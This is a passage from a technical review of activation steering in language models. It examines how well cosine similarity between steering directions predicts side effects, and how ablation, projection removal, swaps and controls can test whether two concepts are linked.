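Side effects were common. After a correction for the number of tests, a third of the entries were significant in Gemma-3-4B and about half in the other two models. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full steering range, whereas random directions moved the scores by about 0.007 points in a small control experiment. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B came from steering towards clear explanations of policy, which raised initiative by 1.09 points. When Ong and colleagues built the matrix twice from separate halves of the prompts, the two versions had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, so there is a stable pattern to predict.

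About 64% of the variance in each matrix lies along one axis, which runs from long answers full of examples and suggestions to terse ones. Many behaviours are therefore linked partly because steering towards them changes how much the model says.

### One cosine for two effects

Imagine that steering towards humour raises empathy by 0.4 points, while steering towards empathy lowers humour by 0.3. If we set each behaviour's effect on itself to 1, the cross-effect matrix is:

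| Steered towards | Change in humour | Change in empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | 1 | 0.4 |
| Empathy | −0.3 | 1 |

The matching table of cosines has the same number in both off-diagonal cells, because cos(a, b) = cos(b, a). Any rule that predicts steering effects from this number alone must therefore predict the same effect of humour on empathy as of empathy on humour. The first effect is positive and the second is negative, so any nonzero prediction has the wrong sign for one of them. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the two effects, 0.05, which misses each by 0.35.

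In general, we can split any square matrix into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. Here the off-diagonal entries split as

(0.4, −0.3) = (0.05, 0.05) + (0.35, −0.35)

and a symmetric measure can recover only the (0.05, 0.05). This applies equally to whitened cosines, to distances and to any other measure that ignores the order of the two directions.

Among the pairs where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). Thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure in Gemma-3-4B are one such pair. When Ong and colleagues randomly split the prompts into halves, at least 95% of the opposite-signed pairs kept both signs in both halves, so noise is unlikely to explain the result.

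Asymmetry only partly explains why cosine predicts steering effects poorly. The antisymmetric part made up 35% to 41% of the squared size of the three matrices, so a perfect symmetric measure could have captured up to about 60% of that squared size, but cosine captured far less.

### How much cosine explained

To test cosine as a predictor, Ong and colleagues removed one behaviour's row and column from the matrix. They fitted a straight line relating effect to cosine on the remaining pairs, used it to predict the missing entries, and repeated this for every behaviour. They also tried several variants of cosine. The percentages are the share of the variance in the held-out effects that the predictions explained:

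| Model | Raw cosine | Best variant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4% | 19.4% |

Whitened cosine predicted the side effects best in the two Gemma models, and raw cosine predicted them best in Qwen. Knowing which to use requires measuring the side effects, which makes the prediction unnecessary.

In Gemma-3-12B, removing the main component that the steering directions shared raised the figure for raw cosine from 0.9% to 23.1%. Removing the main shared component after whitening lowered the figure from 23.2% to 3.2%. Depending on how they prepared the vectors, a researcher could therefore report that geometry predicts side effects in this model or that it hardly does.

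Within each model, all these directions came from the same layer. In a smaller experiment with 26 behaviours, Ong and colleagues took each behaviour's direction from a layer chosen for that behaviour, and the cosine between two directions did not predict at all how steering one affected the other.

A low cosine with the refusal direction is not good evidence that a steering vector will not affect refusals. Developers may assume that it is, and this kind of safety check is the most practical use of cosine. Across about 50 steering directions in each of three models, the correlation between cosine with the refusal direction and the measured effect on refusal was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. The upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals were 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19, which rule out the moderate positive correlation that the check relies on, but not a weak one. The test used ordinary and borderline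 prompts, and the result might differ for deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards.

### What forecast better

Ong and colleagues' own method treats the two behaviours differently. It represents the steered behaviour i by its steering direction v_i, and the affected behaviour j by a probe r_j, trained to predict the judge's score for j from activations four or five layers later. A matrix W, also fitted to data, predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. The forecast is

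predicted effect of i on j = r_j · (W v_i)

The method estimates the product of a reading direction and a writing direction, which determines the effect of steering when later layers respond linearly. Swapping i and j gives a different number, so the method can predict opposite effects for steering i on j and steering j on i. It needs only 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary answers from the unsteered model.

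The table gives the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured side effects of a behaviour whose row was held out:

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe and map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar direction's effects | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

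The probe-and-map forecast predicts better than cosine similarity but is still far from the ceiling. Most of the shortfall comes from the probes. Replacing the predicted change in activations with the change measured during steering improved the forecast only in Gemma-3-12B.

The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is measured than on which is steered. The behaviour the judge scored explained 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, compared with 5% to 15% for the steered behaviour. Some behaviours, such as initiative, change easily under almost any steering. Ranking behaviours by how much they usually change identified the largest effects better than the forecast did.

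The sign of an effect depends more on the particular pair, and extreme cosines predict it surprisingly well, even though cosines in general are poor predictors of an effect's size. In the tenth of cases where the probe-and-map forecast predicted the largest effects, it got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. In the tenth with the most extreme cosines, raw cosine got the sign right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time, and Ong and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the two methods. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

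### Effects that add up without being separate

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether a method designed to separate concepts does better. They used a grammar to generate about 383,000 artificial sentences, each with known labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could control how strongly any two labels, such as science and positive sentiment, were correlated.

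They then trained sparse autoencoders on activations from two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Each concept was spread over many features, but most features responded to only one of the four concepts, so by this standard the autoencoders had separated the concepts well.

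But steering one concept also changed the others. For each value of each concept, Mueller and colleagues turned up the most influential feature and measured the change in every concept with probes at the final layer. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended value by the sum of the effects on the values of the other three concepts. When the labels were nearly uncorrelated, the average score was only 0.25 to 0.33. At 0.25, the unintended effects add up to four times the intended one, but they are spread over seven to nine values, so each averages about half the intended effect.

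The probes performed at chance on one another's concepts, so they were probably not just failing to separate the concepts. Raising the correlation between two labels to 0.9 usually changed selectivity little, which suggests that correlations in the texts used to find the features were not the main cause of the side effects either.

Yet the features barely interacted. Suppose that turning up a science feature raises the log odds of positive sentiment by 0.5, and turning up a past-tense feature raises them by 0.3. Mueller and colleagues call the features disjoint if turning up both raises the log odds by 0.8. Independence is stricter and would require that neither feature affect sentiment. The features in their experiments were far from independent but nearly disjoint, since adding the two separate effects predicted the joint effect with an R² of at least 0.93 and usually 1.00.

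Mueller and colleagues interpret disjointness as a sign that features act on non-overlapping subspaces, and conclude that separate subspaces don't guarantee separate effects. The conclusion is plausible, but they tested whether the features' effects add up and didn't measure the angles between the features. If a later layer computes sentiment as a dot product with a vector w, then w · (a + b) = w · a + w · b for any two feature directions a and b, so even nearly parallel features would pass the additivity test. Their experiment is strong evidence that features can have side effects even when they don't interact, but weaker evidence about whether the angle between features predicts those side effects.

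### Different directions with the same effect

Perpendicular directions can have almost the same effect on what a model writes. In Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, adding a certain vector at layer 8 makes the model respond with Python code, even to a question about building a bomb. Gradient descent can then find another vector, perpendicular to the first, that produces similar activations at layer 16. Repeating the search in the 2,048-dimensional residual stream, with each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones, yields more than 800 vectors that mostly make the model write code.

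One possible explanation is that all these vectors have a small component along a single "code" direction. For mutually perpendicular vectors, the squared cosines with any fixed direction add up to at most 1. If 800 such vectors had equal cosines with the code direction, each cosine could be at most 1/√800 ≈ 0.035, an angle of about 88 degrees. The new vectors are about 20 units long, so each could still have a component of 0.7 units along the code direction.

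This can't be the whole explanation. The average of 20 such vectors would contain as much of the code direction as a typical one of them, but steering with the average of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal. Averages produced code only when scaled up. The new vectors are also nearly three times as long as the original and stop working when shortened to its length, so they may push the model into states that ordinary text never produces. These vectors show that two directions with a cosine of zero can have nearly identical effects, but not how often this happens with directions built from ordinary texts.

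A more ordinary example comes from *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor. The steering vectors were meant to make them mention the cue in their reasoning. Two kinds of vector were differences in means, and two came from gradient descent on example completions. Vectors from one family were nearly perpendicular to those from the other, with cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value. But on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, all four kinds raised the rate at which Gemma-3 12B mentioned the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points. The comparison is only suggestive, because the cosines came from a harder set of questions, GPQA, where steering had a much smaller effect.

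The same experiments also found closely aligned vectors that had no reliable steering effect. When the researchers built vectors for four different cues from template answers, all at one middle layer, the average cosine between the vectors was 0.88 in Gemma-3 4B, 0.71 in Qwen-3.5 9B and 0.88 in Gemma-3 12B. Steering reliably made the model mention the cues more often only in Gemma-3 12B. The two Gemma models had the same average cosine, so alignment can't explain why steering worked reliably only in the larger one. The shared templates may account for much of the similarity between the vectors.

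The effect that steering towards one concept has on another can depend on how the steering is done. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2026) compared five steering methods on 18 datasets covering refusal, bias, hallucination and other aspects of safety. In Llama-3.1-8B, two of the methods made the model less likely to assert facts it had no support for, but they had opposite effects on whether it contradicted a text in the prompt. The method that added the main axis of variation among the activations at every token made contradictions less likely. The other method added a difference in means, built from multiple-choice answers, only at tokens after the user's instruction, and it made contradictions more likely.

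The two methods use different vectors and add them in different places, so we can't tell which difference caused the opposite results. Either way, a researcher who tried only one method would find a positive link between the two kinds of hallucination with the first and a negative link with the second.

Links between concepts also varied by model. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Removing the refusal direction made Llama-3.1-8B much worse at judging everyday moral questions but had a negligible effect on how well Qwen-2.5-7B judged them. We therefore can't assume that a cosine or steering result from one model will hold in another.

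### When alignment did go with shared effects

In several studies, similar directions had similar effects. The clearest case is Moshi, the speech model in which Kuli found that the directions for anger, happiness and surprise nearly coincide, while the direction for sadness differs from them. Kuli had the model read out 720 neutral sentences while steering it towards each emotion, and used a classifier to label the resulting speech. Steering towards sadness worked, with an average probability of 0.65 for sadness. Steering towards anger gave 0.18 for anger and 0.33 for happiness, and steering towards surprise gave 0.14 for surprise and 0.46 for happiness. One could have guessed from the cosines alone that sadness would be the easiest emotion to steer separately.

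The cosine between the anger and happiness directions was 0.69, but the effect of steering ran almost entirely one way. Steering towards anger roughly doubled the probability of happiness, from 0.16 to 0.33, while steering towards happiness left the probability of anger below 0.01. Nobody could have predicted from the cosine alone that happiness would dominate, because the cosine is the same whichever concept comes first.

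In Gemma-3 12B, the model where steering increased mentions of the cue in the reasoning, three of the four cue vectors built from the model's own answers had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82. A vector built for one cue worked about as well on other cues as those cues' own vectors. Vectors didn't have to be closely aligned for steering to transfer. The vector built from logic and reasoning puzzles had a cosine of only 0.04 with the one built from MMLU, but it still made the model mention the cue more often on MMLU. The vectors came from different layers, which may have lowered some of the cosines.

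Zeng and colleagues tested whether a vector built from text can steer image generation, and whether one built from images can steer text generation. Text and image vectors for the same concept were often fairly similar. In the middle layers of UniAR, for example, the two happy–sad vectors had a cosine of 0.47. Steering tended to transfer better when the cosine was higher. The rank correlation was 0.38 over 63 points, not all of them independent, but the ordinary correlation was only 0.22, and the relation differed a lot between models.

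*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compared one influential autoencoder feature in Gemma-2-9B with the most similar features in other layers. Features farther from the original layer tended to have both lower cosine similarity to the original feature and a smaller steering effect. Distance could explain both declines, so this result only weakly supports cosine as a predictor.

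In most of these cases, the two directions represent the same concept or are two attempts to produce the same behaviour. Even in Moshi, the three directions consist mostly of what excited speech has in common. The researchers were asking whether two vectors do the same thing, and a cosine is better suited to testing that than to predicting whether steering along one vector changes the behaviour associated with the other.

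The algebra shows why. Let v₁ and v₂ be directions of length 1 with cosine ρ. We can write

v₂ = ρ v₁ + √(1 − ρ²) u

where u has length 1 and is perpendicular to v₁. If a later layer reads some third behaviour with a vector w, then

w · v₂ = ρ (w · v₁) + √(1 − ρ²) (w · u)

At a cosine of 0.95, the first effect has a weight of 0.95 and the unknown remainder has a weight of 0.31, so v₁ and v₂ will usually affect the third behaviour in similar ways. At a cosine of 0.6, the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, so the remainder can easily outweigh the first effect. Predicting how steering along v₁ affects the second concept's own behaviour is even harder, because it depends on how the model reads that concept, which cannot be determined from v₁ or v₂.

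Ong and colleagues' results fit this account. One of the more accurate methods they tested took a new steering direction, found the already measured direction with the highest cosine to it, and used that direction's side effects as its prediction. This method reached rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.52, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for predicting side effects directly from cosines. Some of this success comes from knowing which behaviours are easy to change, but predicting each behaviour's average response reached only 0.15 to 0.26, so the similarity between directions added information.

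### How much should a cosine change one's expectations?

If Ong and colleagues' 67 behaviours are typical, steering a chat model towards one behaviour has between a third and a half chance of detectably changing another, before we know the angle between their directions. A low cosine shouldn't lower that estimate much, so a developer who wants to rule out a side effect has to test for it directly.

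We can roughly calculate how well cosine predicts the strength and sign of the link. In Gemma-3-4B, raw cosine explained 6% of the variance in steering effects, a correlation of about 0.25. If a cosine is two standard deviations above the average for comparable pairs, the expected effect is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 standard deviations above average. The uncertainty hardly shrinks, since the remaining standard deviation is √(1 − 0.06) = 0.97 of the original. If effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance of a positive effect rises from 50% to about 70%. The same calculation gives 58% for Gemma-3-12B and 84% for Qwen2.5-7B. The measured accuracies for the most extreme tenth of cosines, 66% to 75%, fall within that range.

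An unusually large cosine should therefore raise the odds of correctly guessing the sign of a link from about even to between two and three to one. The cosine of −0.53 between safety and mind-attribution in the tuned Llama-3-8B may be that unusual, which would be a moderate reason to expect that steering towards safety makes the model attribute minds less often. The base model's cosine of −0.12 would not be a reason to expect an effect in either direction.

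Even those odds may be too high for safety. They average over all kinds of behaviour, and cosine showed no sign of predicting the effect for refusal, the behaviour in Ong and colleagues' list closest to the safety direction.

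## Which interventions could confirm or refute a link?

A cosine can at best raise the odds of correctly guessing the sign of a link to two or three to one. A researcher has to intervene on the model to find out whether the link exists. The table lists four interventions, roughly from weakest to strongest, for a model that may link weddings to cheerfulness.

| Test | Expected if there is a link | Evidence against a link |
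|---|---|---|
| Steer towards weddings | Text on other topics becomes more cheerful | The text mentions weddings but is no more cheerful |
| Ablate the wedding direction | Wedding stories become less cheerful | The wedding content fades but the stories stay as cheerful |
| Remove the cheerfulness component from the wedding direction, then steer | The text still becomes more cheerful | The text mentions weddings but is no longer more cheerful |
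| Give one text the wedding value of another | Cheerfulness changes along with the occasion | Only the occasion changes |

Each test should also be run in reverse, from cheerfulness to weddings, because Ong and colleagues found many links whose strength or even sign changes with the order of the concepts.

### Steering and ablation answer different questions

A negative result is evidence against a link only if the intervention worked. Steering towards weddings has to produce more text about weddings, and steering towards cheerfulness has to raise the cheerfulness score, because otherwise the score may be insensitive. In the study of mathematical concepts, Gangloff had each model reread its steered text without steering and measured how far the activations lay along the concept's direction. Steering changed this measurement as intended for 48 of 53 concepts in the 32B model but only 36 in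 the 7B model, compared with about 27 expected by chance.

If steering along the wedding direction changes cheerfulness, the direction can produce cheerfulness, but the model may not use it that way on ordinary text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes steering as evidence that a feature is sufficient for a behaviour in some context, and ablation as evidence that it is necessary on some set of inputs. Steering adds a vector, which can bypass the computation that normally produces the feature. Ablation removes something the model computed itself, so if wedding stories become less cheerful, the model was using it.

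That conclusion depends on what replaces the deleted component. In the earlier film-review example, the average positive review contained 7 units of the sentiment direction and the average negative review contained 2. Ablation sets both to 0, which is more negative than the average negative review. A change in behaviour could therefore mean that the model now treats every review as terrible, not that it has lost track of sentiment. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) avoids this by removing only the deviation from the average activation μ:

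x → x − v vᵀ(x − μ)

In the example, μ is (3.5, 3), halfway between the average positive review (5, 5) and the average negative review (2, 1). This version moves both averages to μ, so the model gets an average amount of sentiment.

A negative result from ablation is weaker evidence than a positive one. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies features found by sparse autoencoders, points out that several features may produce the same behaviour, so deleting one can leave the behaviour intact. Steering doesn't have this problem because it adds a signal.

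Correlated features can also hide the effect of an ablation. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language where "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Even after grammatical number is perfectly deleted, it can still be inferred from the verb. Similarly, a story may stay cheerful after the wedding direction is ablated because it still contains champagne and dancing.

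Guerner and colleagues set out four conditions for the part of the activations that represents a concept. That part should contain all the information about the concept and no other information. The rest of the activations should contain all the other information and none about the concept. A wedding direction built from examples of mostly happy weddings fails the "no other information" condition. Steering along it directly adds cheerfulness, and ablating it directly removes cheerfulness, even if the model handles weddings and cheerfulness separately.

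### Removing the shared component

Projection removal tests for this problem. Suppose the cheerfulness direction is v_B = (5, 0) and the wedding direction is v_A = (3, 4). Both have length 5 and their cosine is 15/25 = 0.6. We subtract from v_A its component along v_B:

v_A − (v_A · v_B / |v_B|²) v_B = (3, 4) − (15/25)(5, 0) = (0, 4)

Removing the cheerfulness component from the wedding vector leaves a vector that is perpendicular to the cheerfulness direction but shorter, so it steers more weakly. Its length is √(1 − ρ²) of the original, where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. That is 85% at the cosine of −0.53 reported by Kim and colleagues, but only 28% at 0.96. A fair comparison requires adjusting the steering strength until the text contains as much about weddings as before, then comparing cheerfulness.

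Suppose the original wedding vector raised cheerfulness by 1 point. If the new vector, with the shared component removed, raises it by 0.8, most of the effect doesn't depend on that component, and later layers must be making wedding text cheerful. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports side effects that persist after projection removal. If the new vector raises cheerfulness by only 0.1, most of the effect depended on the shared component. That component may have come from the choice of texts, or the model may represent weddings as partly cheerful. To tell these apart, one can rebuild the wedding direction from equal numbers of texts about happy and miserable weddings, with the same balance in the comparison texts.

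Interventions often give partial results. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) removed a component that it calls execution-relevant from steering vectors built from example answers. Average steering success fell by about a quarter in both models tested, from 0.281 to 0.208 in Gemma-2-9B and from 0.119 to 0.087 in Llama-3.1-8B.

A drop like this needs a control, because removing any large component changes the vector. One can remove a direction that has the same cosine with v_A as v_B does but is otherwise random. In the example, this also leaves a vector of length 4. A fully random direction would not work, because it is almost perpendicular to v_A and removing it barely changes v_A. If cheerfulness falls as much as it did when v_B was removed, the drop is not specific to the cheerfulness direction.

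Removing a projection can create a side effect. Suppose the model measures cheerfulness by taking the dot product with (1, −0.75). Adding the original wedding direction, (3, 4), doesn't change this measurement, because 3 − 3 = 0. Adding the vector left after projection, (0, 4), changes it by −3, so steering with that vector would make the text gloomier.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

In ordinary steering, the researcher chooses how far to push. A swap takes the amount from another text. With a direction v of length 1, it is

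x → x + v (vᵀx_source − vᵀx)

The swap replaces the component of the activation x along v with the one from the source text and leaves the rest of x unchanged. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that try to separate a model's concepts, is based on swaps of this kind. In an example from *SAEBench* (2025), the relevant part of the activation for "Tokyo" replaces that for "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. RAVEL scores a method on how reliably it changes the intended attribute and how well it leaves the others unchanged. *MIB* (2025), another benchmark, applies the test to the continent, country and language of cities.

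These benchmarks penalize a method for unintended changes, but such changes can be evidence of a link. If no method can make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing the city's language to Japanese, the two attributes are probably linked in the model.

A swap can still copy the second concept by accident, but varying the source text reveals this. Suppose the coordinates are (wedding, cheerfulness), with a neutral meeting at (−1, 0), a gloomy wedding at (1, −1) and a cheerful wedding at (1, 1). If the wedding direction is (1, 0), a swap from either wedding moves the meeting to (1, 0), and any extra cheerfulness in the output comes from later layers. If the direction is contaminated, say (0.8, 0.6), the swap from the gloomy wedding adds 0.6 units of cheerfulness and the swap from the cheerful one adds 1.32. An output that depends on the mood of the source text is therefore a sign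 of contamination.

Swapping a single direction may not be enough. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a subspace so that swapping it changes the model's answer as intended. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used DAS to study how five models represent whether an answer is correct. DAS worked best with one to five dimensions, and 32 dimensions did worse in four of the five models. According to the paper, steering and ablation can't reveal how many dimensions a mechanism uses. If a one-dimensional swap doesn't affect the second concept, it is worth trying a few more dimensions before concluding that there is no link.

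### Controls

Any sufficiently large change to a model's activations alters what it writes, so each test needs random vectors of the same length for comparison. In the steering experiments of *The Confidence Manifold*, random vectors changed the error rate of Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 617 factual questions by only 0.8 percentage points. But in Gangloff's experiment, a random vector accounted for more than half of the apparent effect. Subtracting the direction for a general concept while a model wrote about a more specific one lowered a judge's score for the general concept by 0.18, and subtracting a random vector lowered it by 0.11.

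Random directions are a weak baseline for ablation, because deleting one random direction out of thousands of dimensions removes almost nothing. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) found that ablating a concept's direction reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept 2,552 times as much as ablating a typical random direction. The paper does not treat this ratio as an effect size, because it depends on the width of the model. Ablating the directions of unrelated concepts is a stricter and more useful comparison.

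Measuring unrelated behaviours also helps. If steering towards weddings also makes answers longer and arithmetic worse, greater cheerfulness may be just one effect of a general disturbance. Answer length is especially important to check, because most of the side effects Ong and colleagues measured lay along an axis from long to terse answers.

Steering at several positive and negative strengths shows whether the effect grows steadily with strength and reverses with the sign. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) used 15 strengths with eight completions each, and had a judge score every completion for the concept and for fluency. It combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high. For example, a text that scores 1 for cheerfulness and 0.2 for fluency gets 0.33, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6. The paper reports the best strength for each direction, which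 is reasonable for comparing steering methods. In a test for a link, however, picking the best of 15 strengths would inflate the effect, so the test should use the results at every strength.

It also helps to decide in advance what counts as an effect. Gangloff treated a shift of less than 0.1 standard deviations as no effect, and called a result erratic if it fell below half of the peak it had reached at a lower strength.

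Yes-or-no questions create a further problem, since steering may simply make the model more likely to answer "yes". Suppose steering towards weddings raises the share of "yes" answers to "Is the narrator happy?" from 50% to 70%. The researcher should also ask "Is the narrator unhappy?" If "yes" answers to that question rise from 50% to 65%, most of the first increase comes from a greater tendency to agree. Half the difference between the two increases, 2.5 percentage points, is the effect on judged happiness, and half their sum, 17.5 points, is the effect on agreeing.

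### A worked case: morality, grammar and price

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models' judgements of grammar and price depend on morality. They started with 17 sentences about actions that ranged from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue. They wrote four versions of each, from flawless to badly ungrammatical, which made 68 sentences. In a second set of 68, each action appeared alongside an object from one of four price levels. For example, the nurse in the kidney story wears a watch that ranges from a Casio to a Patek Philippe. This design made morality unrelated to grammar or price.

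One group of 67 English speakers rated the first set for morality and another group of 67 rated it for grammar. Their average ratings were almost uncorrelated, at 0.05. The correlation between the two kinds of rating was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children, which people scored 8.22. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water with "my retirement saving", which contains an error and which people scored 4.95.

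The effect was stronger for price. Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings but only 0.30 with the logarithm of the actual prices. Morality influenced the grammar and price ratings but not the reverse, since the model's moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly (0.97) and had almost no relation to grammar or price.

The link also depended on the model and the prompt. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no sign of it. Reasoning step by step before answering reduced the correlation between morality and grammar to 0.16 or less in all 11 of the other models that had shown a significant one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, adding a definition to the prompt cut the correlation between morality and price from 0.89 to 0.01.

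Cho and colleagues then intervened. They built a morality direction from 48 sentences about good actions and 48 about bad ones. Ordinary ablation of this direction didn't reliably change the models' moral ratings, so they subtracted the component twice:

x → x − 2 v vᵀx

The "double ablation" reverses the component instead of deleting it. It was applied at one layer at a time while the models rated the sentences.

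In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the reversal lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. Its grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and at the best layer the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B showed the same pattern. Ratings of animal sizes, state temperatures and wet weather did not change significantly in any of the three models.

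The improvement is strong evidence of a functional link, because a crude disturbance would usually make judgements of grammar and price worse and would probably affect judgements of animal size too.

Because the intervention reversed the component, it doesn't show how the models would judge grammar without moral information. Suppose a grammar rating equals g + km, where g is the true grammaticality, m is the morality of the action and k is the strength of the interference. Reversing all the moral information would give g − km, which is as far from g as the original rating. The ratings can therefore improve only if the reversal is partial. For example, if half of the moral influence passes through the reversed component, the two halves cancel and leave g. The moral ratings also suggest a partial reversal, because a complete one should have made their correlation with people's ratings negative.

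The correlations could also come from the wording of the questions. Every scale put good grammar, high prices and virtue at the top, so a model that gives low numbers to anything unpleasant would produce the same correlations. Reversing the scales, by asking for the number of errors in a sentence or how cheap an object is, would help distinguish the two explanations. A model that really judges immoral sentences to be less grammatical should count more errors in them, while a model that just gives them low numbers should count fewer.

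Cho and colleagues tested whether the models respond to pleasantness instead of morality, using morally neutral scenes such as a warm bath or a dead rat. Pleasantness had an average correlation of 0.18 with grammar ratings, about half that of morality in the same models. For price, pleasantness mattered more in some models, and in Qwen2.5 7B its correlation with the price ratings was 0.85, higher than morality's 0.73. In new sentences that partly separated the two, morality still had a correlation of 0.46 with price in that model after controlling for pleasantness, so both probably contribute.

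The geometry alone would not have reliably predicted the link with price. In Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the morality and price directions had a correlation of about 0.4 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17. A researcher who looked only at layer 17 would have predicted that the model would assign lower prices to objects in stories about good deeds. Positions were also correlated in base models, so the correlation doesn't require instruction tuning.

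### Perpendicular directions can interact in later layers

Perpendicular directions can interact under ablation as well as steering, but the effect appears only in later layers. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second whenever the first is positive, giving (2, 3). If we ablate the first coordinate before that layer, the layer receives (0, 1) and adds nothing, so the second coordinate is 1 instead of 3.

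In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) compared the difference-in-means direction for refusal with another refusal direction that they had made perpendicular to it. Ablating either one changed how strongly the activations in later layers expressed the other. They therefore propose a stricter criterion than perpendicularity, called representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer under study.

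The criterion's reliance on cosine is a small weakness, because deleting a large component shortens the activation and so raises its cosine with the remaining directions. For example, ablating the first coordinate of (3, 4) raises the cosine with (0, 1) from 0.8 to 1, although the second coordinate is still 4. Tracking the activation's component along the second concept's direction avoids this problem. The criterion also covers only activations, so a researcher still has to measure whether the behaviour associated with the second concept changes.

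### Many vectors have the same effect

Suppose later layers respond only to the first coordinate of an activation. Steering with (3, 0), (3, 4) or (3, −4) then has the same effect on the output, but the cosines of these vectors with another concept's direction, (0, 1), are 0, 0.8 and −0.8. Successful steering therefore can't show that a vector is the model's own direction for a concept, or that its angles with other directions are meaningful.

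Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the general argument that different vectors can have the same steering effect. For small steps, steering with v changes the output by Jv, where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. An exact v₀ may not exist, because a typical model has far more possible output tokens than dimensions, and the same v₀ would have to work for every prompt. But many vectors should have nearly the same effect as v, because Shafran and Geva found that the output is sensitive mainly to about 1% of the residual stream.

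Their experiment is weaker evidence than their argument. They steered two models towards formality, politeness and humour, and adding random perpendicular components to the steering vectors barely changed the scores. But random perpendicular vectors on their own scored 96% to 102% as high as the originals. There is no reason to expect a random vector to make text more formal, so the more likely explanation is that the original vectors hardly changed the scores at that strength, which left little effect for the other vectors to match.

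A practical way to test a link is to build several directions for the first concept, using different texts and methods. If all of them change the behaviour associated with the second concept, the effect is more likely to come from the first concept than from a peculiarity of one vector.

### Pushing activations where the model never goes

Steering can also activate parts of a network that ordinary text never activates. In the film-review example, suppose a neuron outputs max(0, s − 12), where s is the number of units of sentiment. No real review exceeds 12, so the neuron outputs 0 on all of them. Steering an average positive review with c = 2 raises s from 7 to 17, and the neuron outputs 5. Steering does cause any effect this has on the rest of the network, but that effect isn't evidence of how the model handles real reviews.

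Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention, including mean-difference vectors and DAS, all produce activations outside the natural distribution. Swaps can do this even when both swapped values are natural. If natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside it. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour unnoticed. They stress that whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being made. A developer who plans to steer a deployed model needs to know about every effect, natural or not, whereas the claim that training tied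 two concepts together is about the model's normal operation.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how easily interventions can mislead in this way. They added hidden pathways to four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then ran 1.4 million interventions meant to change the number of a verb or the gender of a pronoun. Since they could switch the pathways off, they could tell which interventions had succeeded only because of them. On the pronoun task, when DAS was trained with the more visible kinds of pathway present, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways.

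Checking whether the altered activation looks normal didn't help identify false successes, meaning those that relied on a hidden pathway. On the pronoun task, these tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successes were. Liu and Chen got better results by limiting each neuron later in the network to the range it shows on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This usually identified the false successes, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unnatural.

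In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions failed this check. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on verbs failed it when DAS had to avoid the direction that normally carries the information. The problem seems rare in most of these models, but it can be serious when an optimiser searches for any vector that works.

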